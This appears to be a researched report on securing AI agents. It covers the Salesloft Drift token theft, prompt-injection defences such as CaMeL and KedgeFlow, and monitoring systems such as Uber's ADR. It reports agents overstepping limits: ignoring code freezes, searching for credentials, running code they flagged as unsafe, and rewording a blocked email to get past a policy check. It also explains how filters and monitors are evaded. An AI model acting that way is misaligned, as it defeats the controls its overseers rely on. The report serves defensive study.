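The failed upload is the clearest example of actions that are reasonable separately but harmful together. The agent had good reason to read the report, and programmers publish code on public sites every day. Blocking all such sites would have prevented the leak but also much normal work, which is the argument for a control that considers the circumstances. By contrast, a request for read-only access never justifies an administrator role, so a simple cap would block almost no normal work. The administrator case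 also looks most like an error, because the agent was at least attempting its assigned job. Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for in the mass kill case, so overreach is only the likelier explanation.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product and gives no dates for them. It reports that in each case Claude then found a safer route or consulted the user. The examples show that a current model can propose such actions during ordinary work at a company that knows the model well, but not how many similar actions the classifier let through.

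### A stolen credential: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Someone who steals an agent's token can use its access without going through the agent. The thief doesn't need to trick the agent with a persuasive email, and the model's training against planted instructions doesn't help because the request never reaches the model.

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift connect to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens. When Salesloft released these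 findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

The attacker used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attacker exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesforce itself had no flaw. The tokens also gave the attacker access to email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that companies had connected to Drift. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports Austin Larsen's estimate that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

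One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in on August 12, spent parts of the next few days studying how Cloudflare's support system worked, and on August 17 copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Customers had pasted credentials into some of their support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

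Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but did not mention that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16, so customers also lost the chatbot for 11 days. Revoking the tokens ended the thief's access but could not recover the copied data. In that respect, the theft did more lasting harm than either deletion.

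This was an attack, and the chatbot made no error and did not overreach. The attack would have done less damage if the tokens had given less access. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, and it is hard to see why that required bulk export of every support case. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of internet addresses. Cloudflare saw the attacker log in from rented servers elsewhere, which would have been impossible if Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from the listed addresses. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, along with alerts on large exports. Administrators must update the list when a supplier moves its servers, but employees would rarely notice the restrictions.

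Short-lived access tokens might have helped less than one would expect, because applications often also hold a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens as old ones expire. A thief who has the refresh token can do the same. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The Replit and PocketOS incidents became public because customers posted about them on X, and nobody knows how many similar cases stay private. Security vendors try to fill this gap with surveys. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls for computing infrastructure, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders, 59 percent of whom "report or suspect" an AI-related incident. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), based on more than 2,900 respondents, says that 9 out of 10 organizations suffered a successful identity-related breach in the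 past 12 months.

These surveys count companies, so neither figure measures how likely an agent is to cause harm. Calculating that rate requires counting both harmful events and the occasions on which one could have happened, such as agent sessions or actions. A firm whose agents went badly wrong once in a million actions gives the same answer as a firm whose agents did so once in a hundred. Larger firms run more agents, so they are more likely to have had at least one incident, even if each of their agents is safer.

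The definitions are also loose. Teleport's figure combines reported incidents with suspected ones, and "AI-related" could cover an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. Palo Alto Networks counts breaches of every kind of identity, including stolen employee passwords where no agent was involved. The figures can also be too low. The Cloud Security Alliance found that more than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's, and a company that can't will miss some of the incidents its agents cause.

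Teleport also claims that companies whose AI systems have excessive permissions experience 4.5 times as many incidents as those that enforce least privilege. The cases above make some effect plausible, but companies that grant broad access may also use more AI, and in riskier places. Unless Teleport adjusted for those differences, the comparison cannot separate their effects from that of excessive permissions. With 205 respondents, the groups compared may also be small.

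Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret, because the number of agents may be growing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* cites a figure from another vendor, BeyondTrust, that the number of active agents in companies rose by 466.7 percent in a year. If that is roughly right, companies now have between five and six times as many agents, so even if incidents had quadrupled, the number per agent would have fallen.

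## Which technical limits hold when the agent itself has been deceived?

A limit holds against a deceived agent only if software outside the agent enforces it. No such software enforced Lemkin's code freeze or Crane's written rules. A firewall compares the requested address with a list, and nothing the model writes can alter the list.

The code that enforces an agent's limits must be separated from the code it limits. In all four OpenClaw-type agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over the message-handling code may also be able to switch off the file checks. Operating systems avoid this by keeping such checks in the kernel, which ordinary programs cannot modify.

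A separate check can still be too weak. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a bug-fixing agent whose developers had put a filter between the model and the command line. The filter allowed only listed commands and refused some dangerous options. But two of the permitted commands had little-known features that start other programs, and the researchers used them to run whatever they liked. The filter checked only the text of a command, and many different texts can have the same effect.

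### Sandboxes for files and networks

A sandbox restricts what the agent's process can reach, whatever command it runs. The operating system might let the process write to one project folder, hide the rest of the disk and send all network traffic through a proxy (a relay program) that connects only to approved sites. Any program the agent starts inherits the same restrictions, so the trick with the permitted commands would have given the IBM team access to nothing beyond the folder and the approved sites.

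File limits and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open, a deceived agent can send out every file it can read. If the disk is open, the agent can change a script that another program later runs outside the sandbox, or find a credential left in a file, as happened at PocketOS.

Eykholt and colleagues' second test shows that an incomplete sandbox gives little protection. They tested a platform where customers built their own chatbots and could run code on the provider's servers. The code ran in a container, a common way of isolating programs, but the container could connect to any outside address. It also held internal certificates and service addresses, and it kept files from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. When the team asked the chatbot for code that would open a connection to their own server, the model flagged the code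 as potentially unsafe, then produced and ran it anyway.

A good sandbox can save users time as well as protect them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent in internal use. Because a sandbox limits the damage a command can do, the agent can work freely inside it and ask for approval only when it needs to reach outside, which spares developers from approving many harmless commands. The figure comes from a vendor's use of its own product, and it measures prompts rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented. The reduction also depends on the work staying inside the sandbox, which is more likely for a programmer editing one project than for someone whose agent searches the web all day.

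Sandboxes are among the more common limits in agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges. The paper contrasts products that start open, such as the coding tool Aider, which has no sandbox, with products that start closed, such as Codex, whose container has no network access. It describes the closed kind as safe but obstructive. Boundaries also tend to widen, because users click "always allow" when something blocks them and none of the products has a systematic way to narrow the boundary again.

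A sandbox helps much less with the retailer's support agent. The agent barely uses files, and the things worth protecting are the customer database and the company's email address. Any sandbox has to let the agent use both, so the limits must apply to what it does with them.

### Credentials that fit one task

One such limit is a credential that covers a single task. Suppose a retailer's ticketing system requests a new token whenever a customer writes in. The token belongs to the agent's own identity, opens only the record that matches the sender's address, and expires when the ticket closes. If planted text then persuades the agent to look up other customers, the database rejects the request. This is less convenient, because a customer who writes from a new address, or about an order that a partner placed, must prove who they are or wait for a clerk. Somebody also has to build the link between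 tickets and tokens.

When one agent hands work to another, the credential it passes on should permit less at each step. Tallam takes this idea from macaroons, credentials whose holders can add restrictions before passing them on but cannot remove any. A support agent could pass the billing agent a credential for one order and one amount, and nothing in the billing agent's text could widen it.

An agent does not need to hold the credential for the system it acts on. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for enterprise agents, the agent sends its request to a gateway, a program that stands between agents and the systems they act on. The gateway checks the request, obtains a credential that works only at the target system and makes the call itself. An agent that searched its files for a useful token, as Crane's did, would find none for the protected system. This protection works only if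 the company finds and closes every other route to the system. He and Yu list such routes, including direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, administrators' tools and tokens that a new agent inherits from an old one, but they describe no quick way to find and close them all.

### A checkpoint for each tool call

A gateway can also enforce rules about content. The model's request names a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email, and the gateway checks them against a policy before passing the request on. The retailer could use this check to enforce its rule that details go only to the address on the customer's record. Besides allowing or refusing a request, Tallam's version can remove part of it, hold it until a condition is met or send it to a person, so one bad argument need not end the whole job.

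Writing the policy is most of the work. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model drafted 71 percent of the rules needed. A company that relied on it would be missing nearly three in ten of its rules and would not know which. Of the 21 products they examined, 14 support written policies, but many of these policies are plain-language files that the model itself interprets, which give no more protection than Lemkin's freeze did.

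A policy can also come from the task. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a second model that sees only the user's request and lists the actions it justifies. Software then checks each action the agent attempts against that list. On a standard set of attacks, this cut the success rate from 72.8 percent to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49 percent of legitimate cases. However, the high undefended rate means the agent was easy to fool, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. The method also needs a trustworthy request to start from, which the retailer's agent lacks when it runs at night because its only request is the stranger's email.

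### Two enterprise designs compared

KedgeFlow and a 2026 proposal from the University of Chicago both put the checkpoint outside the agent, but they address different failures.

KedgeFlow covers the gap between approving an action and carrying it out. Suppose the support agent proposes a $40 refund on an order. A controller that the agent cannot influence checks the proposal against the company's policy and independent evidence, such as the payment record. If the refund qualifies, the controller signs a permission for that exact order and amount. The gateway accepts the permission only once and rejects it if the agent has changed the amount, if another copy of the agent has already used it, or if the agent retries because a lost reply left it unsure whether the refund went through.

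He and Yu prove that each permission works at most once and that every request leaving the gateway matches a permission that a trusted controller issued. The proofs assume that nobody has compromised the controller, that all gateways share one record of used permissions which nobody can roll back, and that no route bypasses the gateway. In their tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly 82 successes. The tests involved no language model. A script played the hijacked agent, the target system was simulated, and everything ran on one computer. When He and Yu gave the controller a deliberately lax policy, it approved a harmful change, so the gateway carried it out.

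*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a small program called a sidecar beside each agent. Every tool call, outside request and message to another agent goes through the sidecar, which can allow it, remove parts of it, refuse it or ask a person. Fixed rules decide clear-cut cases. A component that considers context decides the rest, because the same information can be appropriate in one setting but not another. For example, a health app may need a customer's medical details, but a restaurant-booking service does not. The company sets the policy centrally, in a system the agents cannot reach.

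| | KedgeFlow | The network-level design |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Each change to a protected system | Every tool call, outside request and message between agents |
| What it guarantees | The change matches an approved request, and each permission works once | Fixed rules apply whatever the agent outputs; judgments about context carry no such guarantee |
| What it assumes | An honest controller, a reliable shared record and no other route to the system | All traffic passes the sidecar, and the context it receives is accurate |
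| Evidence so far | 58 functional tests, with a simulated target | None; Tran and colleagues present it as a reference design |

The network-level design covers more than KedgeFlow, including cases where an agent tells an approved partner too much, but its claims are less well supported. Its weak point is the component that considers context. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate the information the agent gives this component and so get a leak approved. They also note that the sidecar filters only what agents send, that it cannot follow data once it leaves the company, and that fixed rules fit poorly when agents create new agents as they work.

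Neither paper reports the operating overhead of a real deployment, but KedgeFlow's rules imply some delay. If the shared record is unavailable, no agent can change anything. If the payment system's reply is lost, the permission cannot be reused. Someone must then confirm that the customer did not receive the money before the controller can approve the refund again and issue a new permission. A retailer would probably accept a late refund to avoid a double one, but a team restoring a crashed service might not accept the delay.

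### Taking one capability away

Removing one of an agent's capabilities is simpler than restricting it through the gateways above, and two rules of thumb from 2025 help a company decide which one to remove. Simon Willison advises against combining the three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Together, they would let an attacker steal data through the support agent.

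Meta's "Rule of Two" extends this beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because the third property includes making changes, the rule also covers a planted instruction to delete records or pay a refund.

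The support agent has all three, so the retailer would have to give one up:

| Capability removed | Work lost | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text; customers fill in a form with fixed choices | Any problem a customer has to describe in words or photos | Entering someone else's order number |
| Opening customer records; the agent has only the help articles | Tracking parcels, paying refunds and correcting addresses | Getting the agent to send false or abusive messages from the company's address |
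| Sending and changing; a clerk sends every reply | Answers at night, and much of the clerk's day | Slipping a harmful draft past the clerk |

Each choice removes much of what the retailer bought the agent to do. The form keeps the most automation, since the agent could still look up a parcel and answer at midnight, but a conventional program could do most of that too. An agent without records could do little more than search the help pages. It could also still cause harm with only two properties, because a company's genuine address is useful for phishing. If a clerk reviews the drafts, the result depends on how carefully the clerk reads, and EchoLeak showed that software can leak data just by displaying a draft if it loads images from outside.

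The two rules are most useful for spotting a dangerous combination early, but they don't distinguish between broad and narrow permissions. An agent that can open only the sender's own record still has access to private data, so it counts the same as one that can open the whole database, although an attacker would gain far less from it. Splitting the job into separate sessions helps only if nothing untrusted passes between them. If the agent saves a note about a stranger's email and reads it the next day, the second session has untrusted input too.

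### Tracking where data came from

Removing a capability makes an agent much less useful because the restriction applies to the whole session. A finer approach attaches the restriction to each piece of data, so the agent can read a stranger's email and still send messages, as long as nothing from the email determines where a sensitive message goes.

Systems of this kind usually track secrecy (who may see a value) and trust (whether an unreliable source influenced it). *SPA* (2026) describes how one of them, FIDES, keeps one pair of labels covering everything the planning model has read and checks every tool call against it. If that model reads a stranger's email directly, its whole context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks calls to any tool that requires trusted input. The support agent would lose those tools as soon as it opened its first message.

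One way round this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model can call tools but sees only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is the fullest version of this idea. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a courier's new contact address in this week's messages and send the courier the list of delayed parcels. The privileged model receives only that request and writes a short program to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the list to that address. An interpreter runs the program, keeps the messages from the privileged model, and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks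 the tags on the address and the list, then allows or refuses the call.

If a planted message tells the assistant to forward the customer database as well, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection against a two-model agent cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer can still do damage. For example, the planted message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would try to send the parcel list there. The policy uses the tags to block this, because the address came from an untrusted message and its owner is not a permitted reader of the list.

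The policy would also refuse the courier's genuine new address, because that address came from a message too. The tags record only a value's source, so they can't show whether it is correct. A person has to confirm the address, or the task fails.

### What CaMeL costs

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports an independent test of how many tasks can fail this way, using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The attacks planted text that imitated a trusted record, rather than instructions, so that the agent carried out the user's task on false data. For example, the body of an email contained what looked like a second email from somebody else.

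| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 86.5 percent | 49.1 percent |
| Random codes in field names, which an attacker cannot guess | 83.3 percent | 28.7 percent |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against written policies | 81.4 percent | 22.2 percent |
| CaMeL in its strict mode | 36.5 percent | None of 108 |

Strict CaMeL completed about 35 of the 96 tasks, while the undefended agent completed 83. Few companies would accept that loss for general office work. CaMeL's looser modes let nearly a quarter of the attacks through, partly because a bug in the published code dropped the tags from values that the quarantined model had extracted. The researchers had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer shown to the user, which may account for some of the lost tasks. Their paper presents the attack, so they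 had reason to choose one that existing defences handle badly. Against ordinary planted instructions, the undefended GPT-5.2 agent failed only 0.2 percent of the time, so CaMeL could improve very little on it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of CaMeL, which separates the two models but enforces no policies. It lowered task success on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the privileged model has to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a lookup reveals that another step is needed, an ordinary agent adds it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the program already written. In some runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other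 dates, and the program continued.

That test needed little set-up work. The privileged model must know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added a full description of it to every tool, which they regard as a one-time job. However, they wrote no policies, and writing those would probably take a company longer than describing the outputs.

CaMeL's benefit depended heavily on the model. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several cooperating agents, it cut the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-4.1 from 36.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Against GPT-5.5, none of 949 attacks worked even without CaMeL, so a company using that model would have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL for no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed and attackers in the public competition broke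 every model tested. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on anticipating particular attacks, which matters more when a single success would be disastrous, as with payments.

### Designs that build on CaMeL

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail between agents. They built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated the two, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that also sent the email to the outside address.

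The retailer would face this problem if its support agent passed cases to a billing agent. The proposed fix is to send the request and the data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any request that contains text from a tool. In a test with several agents, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9 percent with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. On the industrial benchmark, the separate channels lowered task success by 3.2 points beyond the reduction from CaMeL itself, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

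Some information can still get past the tags through a program's branches. If a program takes one branch when a secret value is 1 and another when it is 0, an observer can work out the value from what the program does next, even though no tagged data has moved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that follow data but don't track branching are insufficient for some programs. CaMeL's strict mode tracks branching.

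CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so it can refuse a program's last step after the earlier steps have already run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs, using rules about the order of actions. For example, one rule requires that an incident ticket end up resolved or escalated, and another that nobody disconnect a computer without the response team's approval. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the software sends that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. The check assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

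All of these designs need a trusted request to write the program from, and the retailer's agent doesn't get one. The retailer could instead write the program itself, with branches for lost parcels, returns and so on, and let the quarantined model sort each email into a branch. An attacker could then choose a branch but not add one, and unusual emails would go to a clerk. The problem is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the privileged model sometimes cannot know the next step without seeing untrusted content (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more flexible approach that lets an agent keep calling tools after reading untrusted text, within limits set by the labels on what it has read.

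Wang and colleagues found eight research papers on letting users label data by trust, but none of the 21 products they examined offered this. They think the idea fits poorly with how users think about their data. Designs that use such labels also fail some tasks, which seems at least as likely a reason that products lack them. Wang and colleagues, who argue that security research should pay more attention to users, give this less weight.

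### Harm inside the allowed scope

Agents can still cause harm while staying within all these limits. He and Yu give an example with no attacker. A service runs on three servers and needs at least two of them. Two agents each ask to take a different server out of use. Each request is reasonable when the controller approves it, and each permission is genuine and used only once, but the service fails because only one server is left. KedgeFlow as built does not coordinate separate permissions, so preventing this would require another mechanism to reserve capacity for each change.

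Under the strictest arrangement that still lets the retailer's support agent work at night, the agent can open only the sender's record, write only to the address on it and follow only the programs the retailer has written. A stranger can no longer use it to steal the customer database. But a customer can still send a convincing fake photo of a damaged parcel, and the agent can pay a refund it is authorized to pay. It can also misread an honest complaint and refund the wrong order, or wrongly tell a customer that the returns period has ended.

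A cap on refunds limits the loss even if nobody recognizes the fraud. If the gateway allows the agent at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds a day, the company can lose at most $1,000 a day, however an attacker deceives the agent. A customer who is owed $80 has to wait for a clerk, and so does the twenty-first customer on a busy day.

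## What can monitoring catch?

A refund cap limits what the retailer can lose, but the retailer still has to notice that someone is defrauding it and work out how. Both depend on what its systems recorded while the agent worked.

### What a log has to contain

In the earlier attack, a stranger's email makes the support agent look up other customers' records and send them out. An investigator needs five things to reconstruct it.

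| Record | In this attack | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A question about a late parcel | Did anyone ask for the other lookups? |
| What the agent read | The whole email, including the hidden passage | Did planted text cause them? |
| The tool calls | Each lookup and the outgoing email, with all their arguments | Whose details did the agent take, and where did it send them? |
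| The identity used | The support agent's own account | Was it the agent, an employee or a thief with a token? |
| The results | The records returned and the mail server's reply | Did the data actually leave? |

Many logs show that a call happened but leave out its arguments or result. An entry showing that the agent queried the customer database at 2:14 a.m. could describe an honest lookup or a theft. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. If a company requires human approval for a tool but its log has no approval field, an auditor cannot tell whether staff followed the rule, however many events the log holds.

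Logging failed attempts matters too. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, nobody can tell that the agent may have worked around the check.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a log that keeps the action the model proposed separate from the command that ran. The log also records who approved the action, what the approval prompt showed them, and whether the action ran in development, staging or production. The PocketOS agent guessed this environment wrong. For each document the agent used, the log keeps a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The hash helps only if someone has also kept the document.

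There is less agreement about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected, while *Agent Flight Recorder* records only the proposed action. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence of why the agent acted than an explanation requested afterwards, but it is still model output and may leave out what caused the action.

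An intruder may also try to erase the evidence, as the Drift thief did at Cloudflare. Some systems link each log entry to the previous one with a hash, so a later change breaks the chain. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had any such protection. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak reason to skip these steps.

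### What endpoint and network logs leave out

Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records the programs, files and network connections on each laptop. It can show that an agent wrote a file, but not which prompt led to it. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find and fix a login bug. The operating system records file reads, compiler runs and test scripts, but nothing that connects them to the request.

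An agent's own log may leave out what its commands set off. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a claim by Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, that about seven processes run for every action an agent logs. Agents' activity can also look hostile. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that coding agents on customers' machines triggered rules written to catch intruders, partly because an agent that hits an obstacle tries other ways round it, as an intruder would.

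Network logs show an encrypted connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it, and a model running on a laptop produces no outside traffic.

The retailer can monitor more easily than most, because every email, tool call and result passes through a runtime it controls, where it can log all five records. Coding agents on employees' laptops are harder to monitor because other companies write the software.

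### ADR at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of monitoring such agents at Uber. The company's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response, ran on its MacBooks for more than ten months, reaching over 7,200 machines and processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Most of the researchers worked at Uber and were assessing their own system, though they have released the code and the benchmark.

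A small program on each laptop reads the session files of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code once an hour. It reassembles the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and every tool call with its arguments and result, and lists the installed MCP servers and packages. Each run takes about 0.2 seconds. If a user asks for a summary of a ticket, and the agent reads the laptop's login keys and contacts a website, the mismatch between the request and the actions is visible in the record.

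Detection has two stages. A language model first skims every session and dismisses the clearly harmless ones. A second, slower model investigates the rest. It can read the source code of the tools involved, look up known attack methods and check company policy. Before deployment, the team had agents invent new attacks in a sandbox and added the successful ones to the reference material for the second stage.

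Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 simulated tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless. ADR caught 28 of the 42 malicious tasks, a recall (the share of attacks caught) of 67 percent. It raised no false alarms, so its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) was 100 percent. Three other detectors caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms each. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions.

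The fast stage lets some attacks through. When the team removed it and sent every task to the slower model, recall rose to about 80 percent, but this caused two false alarms and raised the cost by 29 percent. On AgentDojo, ADR caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. Both models in these tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and newer ones might do better.

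In daily use, however, Uber's analysts judged 34 percent of alerts to be real problems and 49 percent to be false. The other 17 percent correctly flagged harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The false alarms came largely from long sessions on big codebases, which ADR passed to a person as a precaution. The benchmark could not have ruled this out, because zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 percent, or more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The 67 percent recall was also measured only on the benchmark, so the number of attacks ADR missed in production is unknown.

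Most of the real problems were exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of passwords and keys, in 26 categories, that had accidentally left Uber's network, and the company began replacing them. There were too many to review by hand, and a credential had often left the network before an alert appeared.

Uber therefore added a check that runs earlier. Cursor and Claude Code let a company insert a script, called a hook, at fixed points in the agent's loop. Uber's hook scans each prompt for text that looks like a credential and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2 percent, but this figure doesn't account for credentials it missed. The method works because credentials have recognizable formats. Li and colleagues say that such simple checks fail against attacks that depend on what a tool does or why the agent is using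 it. ADR also traced two multi-step attacks, but both were exercises.

### Agents that nobody approved

ADR works only with tools its developers have written a reader for, so it misses agents that employees script themselves. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a company can find such agents on Windows laptops with their own free tool, Agent Detector.

They sort agents into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside ordinary editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, developer frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting parts such as MCP servers. They also list six kinds of evidence that an agent can leave. The evidence varies even between two agents on the same laptop.

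| Evidence | Claude Code | A home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A recognizable program | Only Python itself |
| Running processes | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network | Connected to Anthropic's addresses | Connected to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
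| History | Time of last activity | None |

The only traces the home-made agent leaves are a shell and a connection, and plenty of ordinary software has both. A script that polls a software registry and runs commands behaves exactly like an agent that polls a model. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins, and a detector can't tell them apart unless it checks what is at the other end of the connection. Agent Detector therefore looks for a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a shell. It recognizes services from a catalogue of 184 entries, using either address ranges that providers publish or Windows' temporary record of the site names the laptop has recently looked up.

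The test used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, each run five times on one laptop. Running with an ordinary user's rights, Agent Detector caught all 12 agents in at least three of the five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone caught nine and ten agents, and each wrongly flagged four harmless workloads: all three twins and a routine package installation.

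Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test favors their tool. They ran each scan seconds after an agent started, and they had corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing earlier results on the same cases. With 12 agents, a perfect score is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent.

In further tests, Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary server absent from the catalogue, one that finished its five-second run before the scan, and one inside Windows' built-in Linux system, which it cannot scan. Of 40 scans at random times, 15 detected an agent that connected only occasionally.

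Scanning only once an hour is a bigger problem. OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the tool needs Windows' record of the site name to identify them, and that record expires after one to five minutes. The tool will usually miss an agent that holds one connection open for an hour. Anthropic has its own addresses, so the tool can identify a connection to it at any time. Someone who wants to hide an agent can do so easily, and a clean report is weak evidence that a laptop has no unapproved agents.

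### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Each day it will catch nine of the ten harmful calls and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 560 will be real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take more than 50 full-time analysts.

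Even perfect detection would add only one more real alert, so improving the detection rate hardly helps. People can use the system only if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 0.05 percent | 500 | 1 in 57 |
| 0.01 percent | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001 percent | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

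A vendor would need to run about 30,000 harmless test cases without a false alarm to show a false-alarm rate below 0.01 percent with reasonable confidence. ADR's benchmark has 260 and is one of the larger ones for this purpose.

Sorting calls by risk can help as much as a better detector. Suppose only 20,000 of the million calls can delete something, pay someone or send data outside, and eight of the ten harmful calls are among them. If analysts read only the alerts on those 20,000, they get 100 false alarms and about seven real ones. They catch about two fewer harmful calls a day than if they read every alert, but they have 98 percent fewer alerts to read.

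The sorting is only as accurate as the company's knowledge of what each credential can do. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent reading a key to a test system is noise, while an agent reading a key to the live system is an incident. Crane thought his token could manage only web domains, so a ranking based on his understanding would have put the PocketOS agent's search for it near the bottom.

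Judging whole sessions instead of single calls also shortens the list of alerts. If sessions average 28.5 calls, as the tasks in ADR's benchmark do, a million calls make about 35,000 sessions, and a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate gives about 175 false alarms. But a long session has more chances to look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate per session would probably be higher than the rate per call.

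Published figures from real companies are similarly lopsided. Intezer's *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), based on the security vendor's own customer data, sorts alerts caused by companies' use of AI into 94.1 percent noise, 5.8 percent genuine risk and 0.02 percent real attacks, or one attack in 5,000 alerts. The genuine risks may be the more useful find, because a company can fix a risky habit before anyone exploits it. AI-related alerts made up only 0.43 percent of all security alerts, but Intezer says their share rose 685 percent between February and June 2026.

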